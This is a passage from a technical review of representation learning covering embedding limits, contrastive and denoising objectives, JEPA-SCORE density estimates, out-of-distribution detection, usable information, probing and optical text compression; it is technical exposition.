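Weller and colleagues also optimised the query and document vectors directly, with no encoder, and increased the number of documents until the vectors could no longer return every pair. Returning every pair from 100 documents took about 18 dimensions, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4. From a curve fitted to these results, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would fail beyond about 4 million documents and 4,096 beyond about 250 million. They present this as the best that any embedding model could do, but a failed optimisation does not prove that no solution exists, and they mention other work that solved the task in fewer dimensions with a different training loss and no margin. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the small cases used to fit the curve.

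The LIMIT dataset tests real encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing. Exactly two documents answer each query, and together the queries cover nearly every possible pair of the same 46 documents. Leading embedding models placed fewer than 20 percent of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25, a conventional method that matches words, scored almost perfectly, but its score fell by 89 percent on a small version of the test that replaced words with synonyms.

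The number of dimensions cannot fully explain these failures. When the vectors were optimised directly, 12 dimensions were enough to return every pair of the 46 documents, yet encoders with up to 4,096 dimensions failed even on this small collection. Training an encoder on similar examples barely helped, while training it on the test questions worked well with only 32 dimensions. Suitable vectors therefore exist for LIMIT, as they do for reproducing long texts, but the encoders did not learn a rule that finds them for new text. On the small collection, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60 percent of the correct documents in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the 46 documents and all the questions together, answered every question correctly.

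## What encoders trained without a decoder learn about the data density

An encoder trained without a decoder has no p(x|z), so it does not define a density model the way a VAE does. Training can still force it to learn something about how common different inputs are, and what it learns depends on the task.

### True pairs and random pairs

In contrastive training, a network learns to distinguish related pairs of inputs from pairs matched at random. A related pair might be two crops of one photograph, or a word and one of its neighbours in a text.

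Suppose the training data contain k random pairs for every true pair. The pair (x, y) comes up with probability p(x, y) among the true pairs and p(x) p(y) among the random ones. The log odds that a given pair is true are therefore

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] − log k

A sufficiently flexible network that minimises cross-entropy on this task will output these log odds, so its score for a pair is a log density ratio minus a constant. The average log density ratio over true pairs is the mutual information between x and y.

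The best-known version of word2vec, a word-embedding program released in 2013, works this way. It gives each word two vectors, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a neighbour, and scores a pair by the dot product of the word's first vector and the neighbour's second. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that, with enough dimensions, the best dot products equal the log ratio minus log k. Training word2vec therefore amounts to factorising a large table of co-occurrence statistics into two sets of vectors.

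Suppose "ice" makes up one in 1,000 words, "cream" makes up one in 1,000 neighbours, and "ice" with "cream" makes up one in 20,000 pairs. Random matching would produce that pair once in a million pairs, so the ratio is 50. With k = 5, the ideal dot product is ln(50/5), or 2.3. Real word vectors only approximate the table, because they have a few hundred dimensions and the vocabulary has many thousands of words.

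The ratio p(x|y)/p(x) does not determine p(x). If x and y are independent, for example, the ratio is 1 for every pair, whatever the distribution of x. More generally, computing p(x|y) from the ratio requires a separate estimate of p(x). Many image encoders learn even less than the ratio, because they are trained to pick the true partner of x from a list of candidates. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score would not change the choice, so training determines the ratio only up to a factor that can depend on x.

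### Denoising and the slope of the log-density

A network can also learn about the density by removing noise. We take a data point x, add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to get y, and train the network to predict x from y by minimizing squared error. The best prediction is the average of the possible values of x, weighted by their probability given y.

In one dimension, the density of the noisy data is

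p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx

where N(y; x, σ²) is the Gaussian curve centred on x. Differentiating that curve with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². The slope of p_σ(y) is therefore p_σ(y) times (best prediction − y)/σ². Dividing by p_σ(y) and rearranging gives

best prediction = y + σ² × slope of log p_σ(y)

The best correction to a noisy point moves it towards higher density. For example, if the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1, the noisy data have variance 5. At a noisy point y, the slope of their log-density is −y/5, and the best denoiser moves y a fifth of the way to zero.

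The formula is exact for the density of the noisy data, which approaches the density of the clean data as the noise shrinks. In several dimensions, the slope becomes the gradient of the log-density, which statisticians call the score. The 2012 result that an autoencoder's corrections can follow this gradient is based on the same relationship.

Diffusion models use the relationship to generate data. Dieleman (2022) explains in *Diffusion Models Are Autoencoders* that training a diffusion model means training a single denoising network to handle every noise level, from faint noise to pure noise. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, this network needs no bottleneck, because its users want its output rather than a compact representation.

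Integrating the gradient of the log-density along a path gives the difference in log-density between two points, but leaves the overall constant unknown. Some encoders need only the gradient. In *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026), a denoising network learns this gradient, called the score, for the distribution of the embeddings. Training then uses the score to spread the embeddings out, as contrastive learning does with random pairs.

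### From an encoder's slopes to a density

The way an encoder stretches and squeezes its input can also contain information about the data density. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, with a density of 1.5 on the first half of the interval and 0.5 on the second. We want an increasing function f that turns x into an output z spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The probability in a short stretch of x must equal the probability in the stretch of z that it maps to. A stretch of width dx near x contains probability p(x) dx. It maps to a stretch of width f′(x) dx, where the density is 1, so f′(x) must equal p(x). Therefore f rises from 0 to 0.75 with slope 1.5 over the first half, then from 0.75 to 1 with slope 0.5 over the second half. Anyone who has f can compute the density from its slope without seeing the data.

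If z has a density q that is not uniform, the same argument gives

log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |f′(x)|

With many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each output changes with each input. Its singular values are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes along a set of perpendicular directions, and their product is the factor by which it scales volume.

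*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA encodes two views of the same input, such as a photograph with different parts hidden, and learns to predict one embedding from the other. An encoder that gave every input the same embedding would make the prediction perfect, so training must also keep the embeddings spread out. Balestriero and colleagues assume that this makes the embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution.

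In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian are about the same distance from the centre. Balestriero and colleagues therefore treat the embeddings as spread evenly over a sphere and drop the term log q. What remains is the quantity they call JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σₖ(x)

where σₖ(x) are the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian at x. Despite the name, it estimates the log-density and not its gradient. The dropped term is not quite constant. For 1,024 Gaussian numbers, it has a standard deviation of about 23 nats, but that is small compared with the JEPA-SCOREs of images under I-JEPA, a JEPA for images, which differ by thousands.

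Balestriero and colleagues first tested JEPA-SCORE on samples from mixtures of Gaussians, where the true density is known. They used 64 to 512 input dimensions and 512 to 4,096 samples. The correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More samples usually raised the correlation, but with 256 dimensions it fell from 0.82 for 512 samples to 0.76 for 4,096.

They then computed the score for large image encoders, including I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MetaCLIP. Within one class of about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the encoders largely agreed on which pictures had the highest and lowest scores. In the bird classes, flying birds scored high and seated birds scored low. Pictures of galaxies, which were not in the training data, scored much lower than ImageNet photographs. These tests are only qualitative, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. The agreement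 between the encoders could come from the data or from something the networks have in common.

### The optimum and many-to-one encoders

The theorem behind JEPA-SCORE assumes that training has reached its optimum, where the model predicts matching views perfectly and its embeddings are exactly Gaussian. I-JEPA and DINOv2 have no term in their training loss that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian. They avoid collapse indirectly, by using a slowly changing second encoder to produce the targets. LeJEPA, a later method by Balestriero and LeCun, does include such a term.

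A second difficulty is that encoders are many-to-one. Suppose the density on the unit interval is the same, but the encoder folds the interval in half, with f(x) = 2x on the first half and f(x) = 2(1 − x) on the second. Each output now comes from two inputs, and its density is the sum of their contributions, 1.5/2 + 0.5/2 = 1. The output is uniform, as before. But the slope has an absolute value of 2 on both halves, so the score gives them the same density, although the first half is three times as dense as the second.

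Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that uniform or Gaussian embeddings fix the total contribution from each set of inputs that share an embedding, but not how the density varies within the set. They answer that a JEPA learns to give all views of one image the same embedding, so the score can estimate the density of the original images, averaged over their views. This answer fails if different images also share an embedding. For example, if an encoder ignores the backgrounds of photographs, we cannot use it to learn which backgrounds are common.

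### Uses and criticisms in 2026

Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (*LeCellModel*, 2026) trained a small LeJEPA on single-cell measurements of gene activity and used JEPA-SCORE to look for rare cell states. Their data don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they treat the score as a relative measure and compare only cells of the same type. In a heart dataset, though, more common cell types tended to have higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

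As a test, they mixed resting immune cells with a minority that had been exposed to a signalling protein, and withheld the labels during training. In three combinations of protein and cell type with well-established responses, JEPA-SCORE identified the exposed cells better than seven other anomaly scores whenever those cells made up more than 1 percent of the mixture. Some ordinary density measures computed in LeCellModel's embedding did worse than guessing. The change-of-variables argument gives a reason to expect little from such measures. If training makes the embeddings Gaussian whatever the data, information about the original density remains only in how the encoder stretches its inputs.

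But Karin and colleagues attribute the success partly to a different mechanism. A small group has little influence on the Gaussian term, and if a few genes are enough to recognise the group, the encoder can represent it with few directions, which lowers its score. They warn that the score depends on training and on how the views are made, and that they cannot yet separate true rarity from the model's uncertainty.

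*Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) uses JEPA-SCORE to steer a diffusion model towards unusual images. When Park and Um ranked CIFAR-10 images with DINOv2, 15 of the 25 lowest-scoring ones were birds and 6 were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. They take this as a sign that the score reflects what is rare in the real world. Computing the full Jacobian at every step of image generation would be too slow, so they estimate only about ten of its largest singular values. That may be enough for steering, but computing a density requires all of them, and Park and Um's own error bound can be large when they keep too few.

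A JEPA's prediction error might also measure novelty. *VJEPA* (2026) shows that a JEPA's squared error corresponds to a Gaussian likelihood, as an autoencoder's does. But this likelihood gives a code length for one embedding given the other, not for an image. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) used embeddings from the video encoder V-JEPA 2 to test whether a related error could find driving clips that deserve human review.

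The test seemed to succeed when most of the interesting clips came from two datasets and the routine clips from a third. Average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the wanted clips first, was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When all the clips came from one dataset, it fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for guessing. The prediction error had mostly reflected which dataset a clip came from. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings reached 0.50, so the embeddings contained relevant information that the prediction error did not capture. Pavuluri and colleagues did not test JEPA-SCORE, but comparing galaxies with ImageNet photographs could mislead in the same way.

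In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) criticise JEPA-SCORE more directly. They scored CIFAR-10 test images with I-JEPA and found a rank correlation of 0.58 between score and simplicity, measured by how small each image's JPEG file is. DINOv2 did not show this pattern on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to enlarging the small images for a network trained on much larger ones. On ImageNet, the correlations for I-JEPA, DINOv2 and a diffusion model were between 0.51 and 0.66. This suggests another reason why flying birds score high, since many photographs of them have plain sky behind them.

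Simple images may really have a higher density, so a preference for them is not necessarily an error. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained other image models on only the CIFAR-10 training image with the lowest density, which was a complex one. For iGPT, which predicts pixels in order, the new density rankings of the test images still had correlations of at least 0.94 with the original ranking. For Glow, an invertible network, the correlations were at least 0.84. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was only 0.13, although it stayed above 0.9 when the model was trained on the most complex tenth of the images instead. The rankings from iGPT and Glow therefore cannot simply reflect how common each kind of image was in the training data. Lu and colleagues did not retrain any JEPAs, so it remains unclear whether this also holds for JEPA-SCORE.

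### When a JEPA recovers the latent variables

Even knowing the data density exactly would not determine the latent variables, because rotating each latent point by an angle that depends on its distance from the center leaves an isotropic Gaussian unchanged. A JEPA is trained with information beyond the density, because its training pairs show which inputs are close to each other.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when this is enough. They assume that the data come from n independent, standard Gaussian latent variables z through an unknown function that loses no information. The second view of each input comes from

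z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The encoder must produce n numbers with a standard Gaussian distribution and make the two views' embeddings as close as possible.

The best encoder provably outputs the true latent variables, apart from a rotation or reflection. Any output with mean 0 and variance 1 is the sum of a linear function of the latent variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 if ρ is 0.9. Any variance in the nonlinear parts therefore makes the two embeddings less alike, so the best encoder uses only the linear part.

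One test used a spiral version of the whirlpool to scramble two latent variables. The scrambled data were still Gaussian, so the scrambling could be detected only from the pairs, and the trained encoder undid it. In larger tests with up to 1,024 latent variables, a linear function of the embedding explained more than 99.9 percent of the latent variables' variance. These tests used an encoder whose architecture matched the function that generated the data, which users could not count on in a real application.

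Klindt and colleagues also give a bound for imperfect training. If the embeddings have exactly the right variances and no correlations, and the loss is δ above its minimum, the mean squared error in the recovered variables, summed over all n, is at most

D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. As ρ approaches 1, the same excess loss gives a weaker guarantee, because the linear and nonlinear parts then have almost the same correlation.

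They also prove a converse. When the latent variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change between views by additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the latent variables are Gaussian.

Many real quantities do not fit these conditions. For example, a camera's viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and the angles of a robot arm's joints repeat after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such cases. If the latent variable is spread evenly over a sphere, and training matches the embeddings to the same distribution, the best encoder again recovers the latent variable up to a rotation or reflection.

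The guarantee for imperfect training is stronger on a sphere than in the Gaussian case, because nonlinear encoders are at a greater disadvantage. If the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 between views, the most correlated nonlinear part has 0.729 on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, compared with 0.81 in the Gaussian case. In Nicollier and colleagues' experiments, matching the target to the latent geometry recovered the latent variables better when training succeeded, while a mismatched target distorted them. A designer therefore needs to know the shape of the latent space beforehand, and nobody knows it for ordinary photographs.

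### Density as a test for unfamiliar inputs

Even an exactly correct density model can be a poor way to detect inputs unlike its training data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If the density on the unit interval is 1.5 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, points in the second half look more unusual. A one-to-one map with slope 1.5 on the first half and 0.5 on the second gives every point a density of 1. The map loses no information, but points from the second half no longer look more unusual.

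Le Lan and Dinh show that a reversible map can make almost any continuous distribution uniform, and that other maps can rank the points by density in any desired order. They argue that whether an object is unusual should not depend on how someone chose to record it. Anyone who uses density to find unusual objects is therefore implicitly assuming that the chosen coordinates are the right ones.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses density models fitted to image embeddings to detect out-of-distribution images. Rescaling each number in the embedding to a standard range made the models more sensitive to changes in image quality, while the original scale was slightly better for detecting new kinds of content.

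The best-known failure of density tests depends on more than the choice of coordinates. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Glow computes density with the change-of-variables formula. It needed 3.464 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 pictures but 2.389 for SVHN. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the codes for SVHN pictures were about 3,300 bits shorter on average. VAEs and models that predict pixels in order also gave SVHN the higher likelihood.

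These are code lengths for pictures with a fixed set of possible colour values, so a change of coordinates would not alter them. The result is consistent with coding theory, even though using the wrong model makes codes longer. A Glow model trained on SVHN, a set of house-number pictures, needed 2.057 bits per colour value to code them, about 0.33 bits fewer than the CIFAR-10 model needed. The CIFAR-10 model still gave the house numbers shorter codes than the CIFAR-10 pictures because the house numbers are much simpler.

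An input can be unusual because its density is too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a standard Gaussian in many dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, where the density is lower by a factor of roughly e¹⁵³⁶. A point at the centre is therefore very unlike a typical sample.

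Their test compares the average code length of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data. It flags the batch if its average is higher or lower by more than a threshold set from held-out data. The test worked on several of the dataset pairs where plain likelihood had failed, although the results varied greatly between models.

The typicality test cannot catch unfamiliar inputs whose code lengths are normal. Lu and colleagues found that adding faint noise to SVHN images made their likelihood under Glow lower than that of CIFAR-10. Less noise should therefore make the two datasets' average code lengths equal, and the test would then accept the SVHN images. Le Lan and Dinh add that if a map makes the distribution uniform, every point has the same density and passes the test.

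Another reply is to correct for complexity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, subtract the size of the picture under an ordinary lossless compressor from its code length under the model:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits. A high S means that a general-purpose compressor does well compared with the model, which suggests that the picture is unlike the training data. Since a compressor also defines a model, S is a log ratio of two probabilities, up to a constant.

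The table shows results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the probability that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Code length alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
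| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The correction helps most when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the training data. It helps less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain everyday objects and scenes like those in CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the result for TinyImageNet fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

Lu and colleagues doubt that such corrections remove the preference for simple images. Their corrected ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity. However, they define their complexity measure as minus the compressed size and label the corrected estimate as Glow plus that measure. If they computed it that way, the estimate would reward simplicity twice, whereas the formula from Serrà and colleagues offsets the preference for simplicity.

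A ratio of two models' densities for the same data also avoids the problem with coordinates, because a reversible change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor at each point. The ratio still depends on the choice of second model. An image compressor, for example, can correct for smooth backgrounds and repeated patterns, but it has no information about which objects the first model saw in training.

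## Whether features that reconstruct well are useful

Suppose a picture shows either a cat or a dog, so its label y is a single bit, and an encoder outputs two bits for each picture. In representation A, the first bit is y and the second is a coin toss r. In representation B, the first bit is 1 when y and r differ and 0 otherwise, and the second is r. Each representation can be computed from the other, so both have exactly 1 bit of mutual information with the label. But each bit of B alone is 0 as often for cats as for dogs.

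Mutual information stays the same under any invertible scrambling. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of encrypted military messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are of little use to someone who cannot decrypt them. Reconstruction error can likewise stay low when a representation is scrambled, because an autoencoder's decoder can learn to undo the scrambling. A low error therefore doesn't mean that the representation is easy to use without that decoder.

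### Information that a limited reader can use

Usable information depends on who is reading. We first choose a family V of permitted readers, each of which takes an input x and gives probabilities for y. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest cross-entropy that any reader in V achieves with x, and H_V(Y) the lowest it achieves without x. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible reader, this equals the ordinary mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

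Suppose V contains only linear readers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a probability. With A, such a reader can gain the full bit of information by putting all its weight on the first bit. With B, its best prediction is always ½, so the usable information is zero. If the product of the two bits is added as an input, the reader can recover the full bit from B as well.

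A linear probe is a linear model trained on a fixed representation. Its weights can compensate for any invertible linear map of that representation, so in principle it gets the same result from a VAE's latent variables before and after a rotation.

Processing can increase usable information even though, by the data processing inequality, nothing computed from x can have more mutual information with y than x has. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. Converting B to A does this for a linear reader. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an encoder can store y so nonlinearly that the total information is high but the usable information is low.

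### The code length of labels

Researchers often use a probe's accuracy to measure what a representation contains. But a powerful probe can learn a task mostly by itself, given enough examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

They use a prequential code. They encode the first 0.1 percent of the labels with a uniform code, then retrain the probe after each successively larger block. A probe that needs many examples to predict the labels well therefore produces a longer total code.

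Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 950,000 words labelled with 45 parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For comparison, they used a control task from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits for the labels in either task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, parts of speech | Code length, random labels |
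|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This layer represents each word without its context, which is enough to memorise a fixed random label but not to decide whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The real labels still had the shorter code, because words with the same part of speech have something in common in the representation, while the probe had to learn the random labels word by word.

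Voita and Titov got similar results with a two-part code that includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the code lengths changed little across ten probe designs. The method is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A short code shows that a probe can find the parts of speech easily, but ELMo itself might not use them in the same way.

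### What an image autoencoder learns first

Minimizing squared error favours the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that identify an object. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured this mismatch on photographs by using PCA to split the pixel data into directions of high and low variance. Most of the variance in photographs comes from broad areas of light and colour, and little from edges and fine texture.

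A small classifier trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, reached 45 percent accuracy using only the top directions, which explained 90 percent of the variance. Trained on only the bottom directions, which explained 20 percent of the variance, it reached 55 percent accuracy. (The two sets of directions overlap, so their shares of the variance add up to more than 100 percent.) The mismatch between variance explained and accuracy was much smaller for images without backgrounds, such as digits.

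Autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first. In a linear autoencoder, the training signal for a direction is proportional to its variance, and in photographs variance falls off very quickly from one direction to the next. Balestriero and LeCun found the same order in nonlinear networks. An autoencoder's reconstructions can therefore look good long before its features are useful for classification.

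In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ImageNet photographs from ten classes. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct the photographs, and the other also learned to classify them from the same representation. The reconstruction errors were about the same, but at a given error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50 to almost 90 percent. The extra training hardly affected the reconstructions because the features it added account for very little of the pixel variance.

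Changing the training task can make features more useful, even without labels. Masked autoencoders are given only part of an image and trained to fill in the rest, which encourages them to learn how the parts of an object fit together. Balestriero and LeCun cite an improvement from about 50 to 74 percent on ImageNet with masking. In their linear analysis, adding Gaussian noise to the input made no difference to classification, and the benefit of masking depended on the dataset and the size of the hidden patches.

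Esser and colleagues give a small example of another approach, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to two views of the same input. Their data lie on two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one for each class, and a linear classifier learns from only 15 labelled points. Features from kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, did not help, even with 1,000 unlabelled points. Features from VICReg, a two-view method, almost separated the classes. Some views were made by rotating each point within its own disc, which requires knowing which disc it is on, but hiding random coordinates also worked and doesn't require this.

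Later image models show that training to reconstruct can produce useful features. In December 2025, Lihe Yang and colleagues described Pixio, a masked autoencoder trained to predict pixels on about two billion images from the web. It matched or beat similar-sized versions of DINOv3, a leading encoder trained without pixel reconstruction, on tasks such as estimating depth and labelling the regions of a picture. Those tasks depend on the position of surfaces and edges, which a network must also get right to predict pixels. Two months earlier, Boyang Zheng and colleagues had shown that an encoder's features can contain enough information to reconstruct images well even if the encoder wasn't trained to do so. They kept encoders such as DINOv2 fixed, trained only a decoder, and got high-quality reconstructions.

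### Text stored as pictures

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) proposes a model that reads images of text, as a first step towards giving language models long texts in compressed form. The system renders the text as an image, and an encoder with about 380 million parameters turns the image into a short list of vectors, called vision tokens. A language model then generates the text from these vectors. A 512 × 512 pixel image becomes 64 vision tokens, and a 640 × 640 pixel image becomes 100.

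On 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens, the model read about 97 percent of the text correctly when there were fewer than ten text tokens for each vision token. At nearly 20 to one, it read about 60 percent correctly. Wei and colleagues suggested storing old parts of a conversation as smaller and smaller images, so that the model gradually forgets them. They acknowledged that reading text back is not enough to validate the idea.

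The ratio compares numbers of tokens, not bits. A text token from this model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so a page of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 kilobytes. Each vision token is a vector of 1,280 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, 64 vision tokens take about 160 kilobytes. As with Kuratov and colleagues' vectors, the potential saving is in the language model's computation.

Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, tested whether converting text to pixels first helps. They compared DeepSeek-OCR's encoder with two methods that work directly on the text tokens' embeddings. One is mean pooling, which averages neighbouring embeddings and has almost no learned parameters. The other is a small convolutional network with 13 to 92 million parameters, which halves the length of the sequence several times. They paired each of the three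 with the same decoder and trained each pair on 500,000 Wikipedia passages.

Lee and colleagues measured reconstruction by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits per token, so a perfect copy has a perplexity of 1. The vision encoder reached 1.14 with about 13 text tokens per vision token, and the convolutional network reached 1.01 at a higher ratio of 15. Mean pooling did worse than the vision encoder, with a perplexity of 1.16 at a ratio of only about ten. The paper's claim that simple methods match or surpass vision at every ratio is therefore not true of mean pooling by itself.

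They then gave the decoder 1,000 tokens of context in compressed form and trained it to predict the next 1,000. They compared this with truncation, which keeps the last few hundred tokens as ordinary text and discards the rest. Finally, they tested the same models on 9,794 questions about facts in the context, such as names and dates. The table shows the results at about fourfold compression. The log-likelihood is that of the correct answer, and values closer to zero are better.

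| Context given to the decoder | Tokens | Perplexity of next 1,000 tokens | Log-likelihood of answer | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1,001 | 4.80 | −1.07 | 39.8% |
| Truncated text | 278 | 5.02 | −2.60 | 13.4% |
| Vision tokens | 278 | 5.08 | −1.75 | 18.7% |
| Mean pooling | 252 | 5.02 | −2.05 | 14.1% |
| Convolutional network | 252 | 4.96 | −1.66 | 21.8% |

Vision was no better than truncation at predicting the text that follows, but it was clearly better at recalling facts, mostly because of where the facts appeared. When the answer was in the last 200 tokens, truncation scored −1.18 and vision −1.66. When it was in the first 200, which truncation had discarded, truncation scored −3.05 and vision −1.74. Predicting the next tokens depends much less on distant text, and even the last 77 tokens alone gave a perplexity of 5.18.

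Good reconstruction also did not guarantee good recall. With 116 vision tokens, the reconstruction perplexity was 1.06, but the model answered only 10.1 percent of the questions exactly. The two results come from slightly different networks, because Lee and colleagues trained the model to predict continuations before they asked the questions. They ran each experiment once and used only Wikipedia passages, and longer contexts could give a different result.

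### How much the decoder guesses

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how far DeepSeek-OCR relies on its knowledge of language. They replaced words with absurd alternatives, changed the order of letters, and rendered pages of random letter strings. The table gives the percentage of text each system read correctly.

| System | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
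|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, 64 vision tokens | 88.0 | 76.8 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 100 vision tokens | 95.2 | 91.6 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 256 vision tokens | 97.9 | 97.3 | 61.7 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4 | not tested | 89.5 |

The fall from about 90 to 20 percent applies only to the smallest setting. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that finds and reads each line separately, lost much less accuracy, but it does not have to pass the page through a few dozen vectors.

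Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from guesswork. In coding theory, this is partly how compression is supposed to work. A random letter, upper or lower case, takes 5.7 bits, while a good language model can code English in less than 1 bit per character. A decoder with a good model of English therefore needs less information from the image. But when the image is unclear, the decoder can substitute something plausible. In one of their examples, the decoder output "expected" for "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated". A wrong account number or surname would be harder to notice than a garbled one.

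They also found that DeepSeek-OCR correctly answered only about 20 percent of four-option questions about the pages, no better than chance, and attribute this to the compression destroying the meaning. Their own control makes this doubtful, because the decoder answered only 27.7 percent correctly even when they gave it the uncompressed text, so it could hardly answer such questions in the first place.

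Stronger models give a better test of whether features that reconstruct well are useful. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, gave vision-language models images of short passages that contained the answer to a question. When the characters were 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the answer for 84 percent of the questions. It answered 55.7 percent of those questions correctly from the image, 66.4 percent from its own transcript and 70.8 percent from the original text. Most of the wrong answers were other names or terms from the same passage.

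The transcript comes from the image, so it cannot contain more information about the passage, but the model can use that information better as text. From the 2-billion-parameter version to the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers that the model could transcribe rose from 62 to 88 percent, but the gap between answering from the transcript and from the image stayed between 11 and 14 points. Models that reason in words before answering had little or no gap, and they usually quoted the passage in their reasoning. When Shi made them skip the reasoning, the gap returned.

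Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, found that a representation that is harder to use can also require more computation. Kimi-K3, a large reasoning model, transcribed images of articles with 99.8 percent of the words correct. Its accuracy on questions was 92.4 percent from the images, 94.7 percent from its own transcripts and 94.8 percent from the original text. It wrote about as many tokens when working from the transcripts as from the original text, but about twice as many when working from the images. At typical prices, where an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the longer reasoning made images 17 to 55 percent more expensive than text for two of the models Ge tested, but images were still 10 to 15 percent cheaper for two others on the same questions.

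### Keeping only what predicts a target

If the task is known beforehand, training can aim for it directly. In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, which chooses a representation Z of the data X to predict a target Y by minimising

I(X; Z) − λ I(Z; Y)

The first term is the number of bits Z keeps about the data, and the second rewards the bits that help predict the target. A larger λ puts more weight on prediction.

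Suppose each picture shows a cat or a dog, on grass or on sand, and all four combinations are equally common. Storing both facts takes 2 bits. If the target is the animal and λ is above 1, the best Z stores 1 bit for the animal and nothing about the ground. If λ is below 1, the best Z stores nothing, because the penalty for storing a bit about the animal is larger than the reward. If the target is the ground, the best Z drops the animal instead.

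This is rate-distortion theory with a different distortion measure. Because Z depends only on X, the information lost about the target is

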